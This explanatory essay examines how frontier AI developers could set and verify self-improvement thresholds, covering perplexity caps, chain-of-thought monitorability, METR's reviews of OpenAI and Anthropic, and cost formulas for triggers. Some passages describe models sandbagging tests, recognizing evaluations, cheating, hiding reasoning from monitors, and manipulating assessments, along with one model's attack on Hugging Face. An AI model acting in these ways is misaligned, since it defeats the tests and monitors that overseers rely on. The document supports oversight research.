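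The most serious weakness of perplexity is that it doesn't reflect improvements outside pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step before answering greatly increases what it can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart, although they came out almost three years apart. Reasoning models appeared during that period, and the measures of AI progress discussed earlier began to rise faster. Nearly all of that progress would have happened without crossing a limit set just below GPT-4's score.

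Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He used open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and test. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the best models normally gained 10 points a year, they would still gain about 5 under a cap. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other data.

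A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov isn't sure the estimate applies to the leading closed models, or to a world with a real cap, where companies would have a strong reason to move people and chips from pretraining to other methods.

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's proposal on December 4 by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and says a complete system for pacing development would have to address them. One drawback is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

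### What a developer would have to show

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it. More limits would follow. In a separate statement, OpenAI says that progress beyond each threshold should require a demonstration that sufficient safeguards are in place, which puts the burden of proof on the developer that wants to continue.

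OpenAI wants the condition for the first threshold to be monitorability, meaning how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Pachocki expects existing methods for checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. He suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as one milestone. He expects AI to help with this research, but probably not enough to keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining.

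PYMNTS reports that Pachocki's proposal does not yet set a first limit or a date, and a "successor" to current monitoring could mean anything from a modest improvement to a reliable way of detecting deception. Developers would have to agree on a test of monitorability as well as a perplexity score. Otherwise, each company could decide for itself when it had met the condition.

OpenAI wants the standards to be shared because a company that stops alone may fall behind competitors that continue. It says its pause in September came at "a real competitive cost". Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that Pachocki suggested in September that company policies such as the *Preparedness Framework* might need to become widely mandated standards. OpenAI also proposes limits on how far even a perfectly aligned AI should surpass people, since people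 might be unable to control something so far beyond their understanding. Those limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

Better pretraining may make the monitoring condition harder to meet. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought would miss that work. As a company approaches the first limit, its main monitoring tool could therefore weaken just when the company has to show that its monitoring is good enough. The post recommends that every frontier developer publish how perplexity relates to the length of task its models can complete without visible reasoning, as OpenAI has already done. That task length could be one of the "other measurements" in the first limit, because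 it would show how much a model can do without the monitor detecting it.

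## Who verifies whether a threshold has been crossed?

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves whether one of their models has crossed a self-improvement threshold. Outside groups can supply evidence and publish objections, but neither company's policy lets them overrule the decision.

### From test results to a decision

At OpenAI, staff run a set of automated tests before releasing a model. They decide in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a closer study, which may include outside testing.

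OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI publishes a description of the tests, the results and its reasons for releasing the model, but may redact or summarize them to protect trade secrets or safety.

OpenAI's advisory group considers test scores but isn't bound by them. OpenAI calls the finding a "holistic judgment", so the group could conclude that a model is below the threshold even if it scores above the preset line.

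The same discretion also lets a company be cautious. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its next model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. A safety rule needs this burden of proof, but OpenAI presents it as an example of what it has done and doesn't promise to apply it every time.

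Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The company's own specialists assess the models and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development may continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public sees a redacted version.

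Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 8, made the finding harder for outsiders to check. Instead of comparing its progress with 2018–2024, Anthropic now asks whether progress is twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has observed without such help. If both are true, it only has to be "plausible" that automation caused much of the doubling. That wording makes the trigger more sensitive, which suits a safety rule, but nobody can calculate either baseline without Anthropic's records.

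The policy requires Anthropic to commission an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that the company itself has found to be over the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the policy therefore doesn't require an outside review of that conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, and Anthropic has invited reviewers when it didn't have to.

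### What outsiders have tested

One critic who reviewed the GPT-5.5 system card found no outside tester for self-improvement, although two outside organizations had tested the model's biological capabilities and three had tested its hacking skills.

METR (2026) ran a related test on OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, trying to measure its time horizon on software tasks. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. The estimate varied so much depending on how cheating was scored that it would have been of little use in deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold. A time horizon also doesn't measure how much a model speeds up OpenAI's research.

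Anthropic has cited outside tests of AI research skills for several recent models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 1, reports that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own view that the model remained well below the company's human researchers. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from three weeks later, again describes external testing as consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, this time that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration. This consistency offers only modest support, because tests of a single model can show that it would struggle to replace researchers, but not how fast the company as a whole is progressing.

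The most detailed public check of a threshold finding is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR saw the survey questions, which Anthropic hadn't published. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Even if all 16 employees had chosen that answer, the real chance could have been 2 percent or 45 percent.

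Five of the 16 people first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR had no reason to think the company put strong pressure on them. But following up only with people whose answers implied more risk can bias the result toward lower risk.

METR began the review on March 6 and published it on May 8. By then, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review didn't cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it made no redactions.

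In its October assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, METR had much deeper access but could publish less of what it saw. METR says that it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them.

A few days after the assessment appeared, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that Anthropic couldn't say this with confidence when METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times. The estimate applies to a newer internal model, though thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in capability. METR's interval includes 2, so its estimate can't settle the dispute.

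### What a verifier would need

To recompute a claim about slope or curvature, a verifier needs a dated copy of the threshold and the planned analysis, including the link scale, the task families and the rule for when to stop testing. The date shows whether the developer made these choices before seeing the scores.

The verifier also needs to know every score and the resources spent to reach it, including scores for versions the developer abandoned. Curvature is especially easy to distort by omission, because leaving out one score can change its sign.

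Stored copies of earlier models let the verifier repeat the measurements. Suppose a developer reports scores of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.62 for three successive versions. The gains are 0.05 and 0.07, so improvement seems to be speeding up. The verifier retests all three and gets the same scores for the first and last, but 0.57 for the middle one. The gains are now 0.07 and 0.05, so improvement seems to be slowing down.

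Some of the tasks should be new to the developer, since a developer can train its models on familiar tasks, even by accident. The verifier has to replace these held-out tasks periodically, because running them on the developer's computers may reveal them. If the new tasks are harder or easier, the slope will change for that reason alone. Running the stored models on the new tasks corrects for this.

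To work out how much of a speed-up AI caused, the verifier also needs internal records of how many people worked on each project, how the company allocated its chips, what it spent on running AI agents, who proposed and carried out each experiment, and which improvements reached the next model. In its May review, METR recommended that Anthropic report similar evidence, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on various research inputs.

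These records are the hardest to share. A verifier can test a model over the internet without learning how the company built it, and a table of scores reveals little about methods. But a list of the changes that made the next model better reveals much of how to build it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's assessment by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

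McCandlish's argument is serious, because publishing proof of a dangerous acceleration could help to spread it. The argument would also suit a company with something to hide, and the public can't tell the two cases apart. A verifier who has seen the redacted material can tell them apart, so it matters that METR has the right to say that its findings depended on redacted evidence.

Letting a verifier read the records in confidence and publish only its conclusions is a workable compromise, but readers then have to trust the verifier's judgment. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Having a second group review the same records could show how much the conclusion depends on who interprets them.

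### When the model distorts the test

A finding that a model is below a threshold is reliable only if the model performed as well as it could on the tests. Some models can recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, and a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

Sandbagging can distort the measured rate of improvement even more than it distorts a single score. Suppose three successive versions of a system can solve 50, 60 and 70 percent of the tasks in a test. The first does its best, the second deliberately fails 5 percent of the tasks it could solve, and the third deliberately fails 15 percent of them. Their scores are 50, 57 and 59.5 percent, so a steady gain of 10 points per version appears to slow to 7 points and then 2.5.

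Cheating usually raises a model's score. But it can hide the model's ability if testers count every run with cheating as a failure, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. To address sandbagging, its policy calls for either tests that overcome it or a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. An upper estimate is the right basis for a safety decision, but testers can correct for sandbagging only if they suspect it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

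AI can also influence the evidence when it helps with the assessment. According to Anthropic's policy, once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts must consider whether it has manipulated the results. This is already a practical concern because Claude rates the tasks in Anthropic's index of research automation.

Internal records offer some protection against a model that fails tests on purpose. If the model still did its real work well, it would speed up the company's research, and a verifier might notice that the records don't match the test results.

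### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

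Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organizations on November 16. The table lists what each group will do and one important limit on its work.

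| Evaluator | Company | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) | Anthropic | Details still open when Anthropic announced it | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
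| METR | OpenAI | Look for misaligned behavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the OpenAI projects is designed to measure self-improvement. thezvi welcomes them but argues they fall well short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages, can talk only to certain people and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

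These terms are still better than those of OpenAI's summer pilot. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI staff accompanied on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the November agreement, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

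METR's access at Anthropic is the best opportunity so far to check a self-improvement finding, because it covers the company's risks in general and includes internal tools. McCandlish says the October assessment was a separate project, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work. Staffing may be a bigger problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

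Faculty's independence is open to question. Its parent company, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC, in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators would find internal records harder to interpret.

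### Who should make the finding?

Developers have practical reasons to keep the decision in-house. Their staff know the models best and can act quickly. OpenAI announced its August cybersecurity finding within a day, while METR's review of a single section of a Risk Report took nine weeks. Outsiders could leak secrets to competitors. Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organizations or procedures for reviewing risk reports, so it treats outside review as an experiment.

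Critics answer that a company has too much to lose from an unwelcome finding, especially when it is preparing to sell shares to the public. The developer also chooses the evaluators and controls their access. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the group accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access to models. A company that disliked its conclusions could withdraw that access. Anthropic writes that in the long term it is probably best for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

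The need for speed is a good reason to let a company declare that its model has crossed a threshold, but a weak reason to let it declare that the model is safely below one. The company could start safeguards as soon as its own staff suspected a crossing, and lift them only after an outside body agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold. A slow review would then delay the company without leaving the public unprotected.

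For now, outside checks are mostly voluntary, including those that six companies accepted in the White House accord of September 29. Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, the year OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher. How much these audits reveal about self-improvement will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. Anthropic already plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its policy, but the reviewers look only at procedure. They could confirm that the right people had approved a Risk Report even if its conclusion was wrong. To catch such an error, an auditor would need the research records and the authority to repeat the analysis.

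## Should a threshold be set low or high?

A system reaches a low threshold early, while it still contributes only modestly to AI research. A low threshold is therefore easy to meet as a certificate but strict as a safety trigger, because safeguards start early. A high threshold such as "superhuman research scientist" would be very demanding as a certificate, but as a safety trigger it would exempt every system that only matched the best human researchers.

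A developer can also make a threshold stricter without lowering it, by acting on weaker evidence that a model has crossed it. The developer therefore has to choose both the level of the threshold and how probable a crossing must be before acting.

### How likely must a crossing be?

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that its system has crossed a threshold. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed crossing. If the developer brings in safeguards, it loses F when the system hasn't crossed, which is an average cost of (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, it loses M when the system has crossed, an average cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

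p > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing does 20 times as much damage as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of a crossing is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. For a certifier, a false alarm is usually the worse mistake. If it does 19 times as much damage as a missed crossing, the certifier should act only when the probability is above 95 percent.

The same evidence can therefore justify safeguards without justifying a certificate that the threshold has been crossed. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, and if the interval around that estimate is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. A certifier who needs 95 percent confidence would refuse the certificate, but a safety rule set at 5 percent would already apply.

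Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe the same trade-off without the formula. The more a company or regulator worries about missing a danger, the lower it should set the threshold, which leaves a margin of safety. They suggest a larger margin for more serious and less reversible harms. People will disagree about how large it should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point about rules for deciding which companies need an audit, since some people are more willing to accept unnecessary audits and others are more willing to accept that dangerous systems will escape scrutiny.

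### Where the rule falls short

Nobody knows how much harm a missed threshold crossing would do. Aviation regulators in the United States can require that the chance of a catastrophic failure stay below one in a billion per flight-hour, because they have long records of flights and accidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a similar analysis of automated AI research isn't feasible at present, because it has no precedent. The factor of 20 is a judgment, and a factor of 5 or 500 would be as hard to refute.

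A company that sets its own threshold bears most of the loss from a false alarm, but a missed crossing could harm everyone. If a miss does 20 times as much damage as a false alarm, but the company expects to bear only a twentieth of that damage, the two mistakes are equally bad for the company. It then minimizes its own expected loss by acting only when the probability of a crossing is above 50 percent. Koessler and colleagues argue for this reason that regulators have better incentives than companies to define such limits, as well as more legitimacy.

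The formula also assumes that the safeguards work. Suppose they cost K whether or not the system has crossed, and prevent a share e of a harm H. They are then worth their cost when

p > K / (eH)

If the harm is 21 times the cost and the safeguards work perfectly, this gives the same 5 percent as before. If the safeguards prevent only half of the harm, the figure rises to almost 10 percent. A developer with poor safeguards could use the higher figure to justify doing less, when it might be better to pause.

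Finally, average harm is the same for one enormous disaster as for many small ones with the same total deaths, but some regulators set stricter limits on the enormous one. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, which accepts an accident with 10 deaths at a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. For equal average harm, an accident with 1,000 deaths would have to be 100 times as rare, but the Dutch limit requires it to be 10,000 times as rare. A similar aversion to large losses would push the trigger for self-improvement safeguards well below 5 percent.

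### How early must the trigger be?

Even a developer that detects every crossing needs time to respond. The lead time is the time between a threshold's trigger and the point at which the safeguards it calls for are working. A system can also pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. If L is the lead time, T the time between tests and d the time in which the measured quantity doubles, then

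trigger = dangerous level / 2^((L + T)/d)

Suppose safeguards take 8 months to build and tests happen every 4 months. A system that passes the trigger just after a test could then grow for 12 months before the safeguards are working. If the measured quantity doubles every 4 months, it would double three times in that period, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of 89 days, it must be set at about one seventeenth.

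| Lead time | Time between tests | Trigger, 4-month doubling | Trigger, 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 months | 1/8 | 1/17 |
| 8 months | 1 month | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| 2 months | 4 months | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 10 months | 4 months | 1/11 | 1/28 |

The last row adds two months for an outside review before work on the safeguards begins, about as long as METR took to review one section of an Anthropic report. In the third row, a developer that builds most of its safeguards in advance can wait until the system is at a third of the dangerous level instead of an eighth, which gives it a commercial reason to start early.

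Developers can also schedule tests by growth instead of by date. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, planned evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic at the time committed to testing at every fourfold increase. If testers checked at every doubling of the quantity that matters, it could grow by no more than a factor of two between tests, however fast the system improved.

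The calculation is least reliable where it matters most, because self-improvement could shorten the doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, nearly five doublings fit into 12 months instead of three. The trigger then has to be at about 1/28 of the dangerous level instead of 1/8, so a trigger based on the old trend would be more than three times too high.

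All of this depends on knowing the dangerous level and measuring a quantity that grows exponentially, such as a time horizon. It doesn't apply directly to a threshold based on the pace of progress, because there is no established trend in how quickly that pace rises.

Rules need lead time too. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached a Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the rewrite was still under way in mid-August 2026, two weeks before OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. (The breach in the title was an attack by another OpenAI model on a company that hosts AI models.)

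### Is a fivefold speed-up too late?

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a lagging indicator, which is met when progress has been five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. A critic argued in May 2026 that this indicator comes too late and that nobody can measure it.

The critic takes "several months" to mean six, assumes that the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold and stays there, and concludes that about three years of progress would pass before the threshold applied. That estimate is slightly high, because six months at five times the normal pace is 30 months of progress, or two and a half years. Three years would be right if the pace first climbed steadily from normal to fivefold over two months, since it would average three times normal and add another six months of progress. Even if "several months" meant three, the fivefold pace would bring 15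 months of progress, which is a lot to allow before a halt, and the critic expects the pace to keep rising past fivefold.

On measurement, the critic points out that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, say how to recognize equivalent progress or specify the number of months. The critic also cites an Epoch AI estimate of how long algorithmic efficiency takes to double, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that uncertainty this large could hide a fivefold acceleration.

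If testers knew both the old and the new doubling time this imprecisely, and the errors were independent, a measured fivefold speed-up would have an interval of roughly 2.2 to 11. The interval excludes 1, so testers could tell that progress had sped up a great deal. But the rule requires them to tell a factor of 3 from a factor of 5, and they couldn't do that. With only a few months of new data, the interval would probably be wider.

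Precise wording doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that Anthropic's highest research threshold at the time was defined fairly exactly in numbers, but that the company hadn't said how it would measure it.

Anterola and colleagues offer a way to measure the fivefold criterion. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index and propose that a company has crossed the threshold if its scores rise at least five times as fast as in a fixed baseline period, over at least three months. They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index:

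- **Baseline:** from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.
- **Recent progress:** from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, it rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year.

The ratio is 2.7, so Mythos Preview doesn't cross the threshold. Crossing it would have required a gain of about 20 points in three months, more than Anthropic made in the whole baseline year. Mythos Preview would have crossed a threshold set at a factor of 2 on the same data, although Anthropic's own threshold also depends on whether AI caused the speed-up.

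Anterola and colleagues chose a threshold of five times the normal pace because they wanted a floor that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted. They reason that three months at that pace yields 12 months of extra progress, the same as a year at twice the normal pace. But a floor that all three companies already accept can't be stricter than the laxest company's rule. The researchers also acknowledge that the test is backward-looking, since the gains that produced a new model came before that model could help with research.

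A company could also lower its result by delaying a release, because the formula divides each gain by the time between releases. A gain of 22 points in 90 days is 5.5 times the baseline pace, but holding the model back for another two weeks would reduce that to 4.7. Anterola and colleagues note this possibility and suggest outside audits, or using the date when a model became available inside the company.

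### Would a two-month time horizon work better?

The same critic proposes that developers halt when an independent body finds that METR's time horizon has reached two months. The critic chose two months because a good researcher without AI needs about that long to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. The critic admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary and may still be too permissive.

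This has clear advantages over the fivefold criterion. It is a single number that outsiders can estimate, and nobody has to wait several months to see whether a speed-up lasts. But "two months" needs defining, because it could mean about 350 hours of full-time work or about 1,460 hours on the calendar. The critic expects roughly two years to prepare, assuming time horizons double every 3.5 months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, that matches the calendar figure. But time horizons count working time, so the same trend reaches the threshold of 350 hours in about 17 months.

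METR's current tasks can't measure it either, as the wide range of estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The highest estimate, over 270 hours, puts the model almost at the proposed limit, while the lowest, 11 hours, puts it five doublings below.

A halt can start quickly, but it will last until safeguards are ready. To have safeguards working by 350 hours, a developer would need to start preparing at about 44 hours if the doubling time is four months, or at about 20 hours if it is 89 days, according to the lead-time calculation. The middle estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 71 hours, which is past both starting points.

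A time horizon doesn't show how much a model speeds up research, so it would be a poor basis for certifying that a system is improving itself, though it is tolerable as an early trigger for safeguards.

### The case for higher thresholds

False alarms waste compute or time. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute overhead. Monitoring a harmless system for four months would therefore waste as much compute as running it for about 24 days, while an unnecessary pause of the same length would lose the full four months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company's newer safety requirements slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet them.

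The public also loses when useful systems arrive late. OpenAI cites faster scientific discovery, new treatments and better defenses against cyberattacks as benefits. Koessler and colleagues agree that larger benefits can justify a higher threshold, but warn that company revenue is a poor guide to benefits such as basic scientific advances. They also criticize companies for setting thresholds based on whether a capability *could* cause a catastrophe, without considering how likely that is. Such a threshold can be too low, because other barriers may prevent the harm.

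Competition weakens the case for a company to pause alone. If its pause would prevent only a quarter of the harm because competitors would soon build the same system, e in the formula above falls to 0.25. The probability needed to justify a pause then rises from 5 to 19 percent. This reasoning is sound for one company but dangerous if they all use it. Koessler and colleagues warn that each developer could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

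A threshold can also be so low that nobody keeps to it, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows that this danger is real. Suppose a low threshold would prevent 90 percent of the harm if a company kept to it, but the chance of that is only 50 percent. A higher threshold would prevent 60 percent, and the company has a 90 percent chance of keeping to it. The higher threshold would then prevent more harm on average, 54 percent against 45 percent.

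But not every revision weakens standards. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI says the changes around its rewritten framework tighten them. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that rules for frontier AI must be able to change because the field moves so fast. Koessler and colleagues point out, though, that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, so a looser threshold deserves more suspicion if the company adopts it after seeing a result that would have crossed the old one.

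### Early-warning stages

Starting less burdensome measures early and more burdensome ones later removes much of the conflict between low and high thresholds. Suppose, as before, that a pause causes a loss of 1 unit and would prevent a harm of 21, so it is justified when the probability of that harm is above 5 percent. Monitoring that causes a fifth of the loss and prevents half of the harm is justified above about 2 percent.

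Other industries already use an upper and a lower limit in this way. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. A risk below the lower limit requires no further action. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than the benefit is worth. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find this middle standard vague and worry that it stifles innovation.

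*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) tentatively suggests a hundredfold gap in risk between two of Anthropic's early safety levels. If the later level began at a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths, the earlier one would begin at 1 in a million. If that risk doubled every four months, a company would have about 27 months to prepare, more than twice the 12 months in the lead-time example. But risk may not grow so smoothly, and a single new ability could raise it most of the way to the later level at once.

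OpenAI intends its High threshold for self-improvement as an early warning. But it doesn't say which preparations for Critical it must have finished by the time a model reaches High, or how much time it expects between the two levels, so outsiders can't check whether the warning comes early enough.

OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. This is better than waiting for proof, but if "likely" means a chance above 50 percent, the standard is appropriate only if a missed crossing is no worse than a false alarm.

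In the 2023 version, thezvi saw another problem with halting only at Critical, which is that the developer has by then already built a critically dangerous model. He argued that developers should stop when further work could plausibly take a model past the Critical threshold, and that the Critical thresholds were too high anyway. Version 2 partly addresses this by requiring extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. For self-improvement, however, it still calls for a halt only once a model has reached that level.

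### Treating "cannot rule out" as a crossing

A developer can also keep the same threshold and act as soon as it can no longer show that a model is below that threshold. If it has to be 95 percent sure to show this, it acts whenever the chance of a crossing is above 5 percent. The cost rule gives roughly the same cutoff when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 followed this approach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also added monitoring for risky actions, while stressing that its finding was preliminary. OpenAI confirmed the finding on September 1. By acting on the early alarm, it had restricted the model several weeks sooner than if it had waited for proof. However, one correct alarm is little evidence of how often such alarms would be false.

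Companies have also done this in biology. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and GPT-5 that August as models whose developers applied a threshold as a precaution. Anthropic kept the same classification for its later models through Mythos Preview, almost a year afterward. Ruling out a capability tends to get harder as models improve, so a precautionary classification could become permanent even if it was a false alarm. Developers therefore need to say in advance what evidence would justify lifting the safeguards.

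This approach needs good tests, because imprecise ones can't show that even a weak model is below the threshold. Anthropic has conceded that a crossing of its own research threshold was "plausible", so tests for self-improvement may already be close to that situation. For now, the measures that follow from "cannot rule out" should probably be ones a company can keep in place for a long time, such as monitoring and security, with a halt reserved for stronger evidence.

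### Clauses tied to competitors

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The critic of the fivefold criterion calls this provision an escape hatch.

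The conditions prevent OpenAI from using the clause in secret or cutting its safeguards below its rival's. But OpenAI could still lower its standard to just above that of the least careful competitor. The condition about overall risk offers weak protection if several developers use such a clause in turn. Suppose five companies each raise the risk by 2 percent over whatever level they find. Each can call its own contribution negligible, but together they raise the risk by about 10 percent. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommend limits on the absolute risk added above a baseline instead of limits relative to it, partly because the baseline can shift and companies can pick the estimate that suits them.

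The clause fits self-improvement especially badly. A rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model easier to control, whereas OpenAI's refusal to help people make weapons may achieve little once a rival has released a model that provides the same help. The danger from self-improvement also arises mostly from a company's internal use of its model before release, and outsiders rarely have the records to confirm what a rival is doing internally.

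A clause could instead hold companies to a shared, higher standard. Anterola and colleagues argue that a common minimum, which outsiders can check, would reduce the pressure to match the weakest rule while leaving each company free to be stricter. OpenAI wants shared standards for a similar reason. If all the leading developers had to stop at the same point, a false alarm would delay them all without making any of them fall behind the others, so they could accept a lower threshold. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found that no other developer had agreed to OpenAI's proposed limits when the company published them in November.
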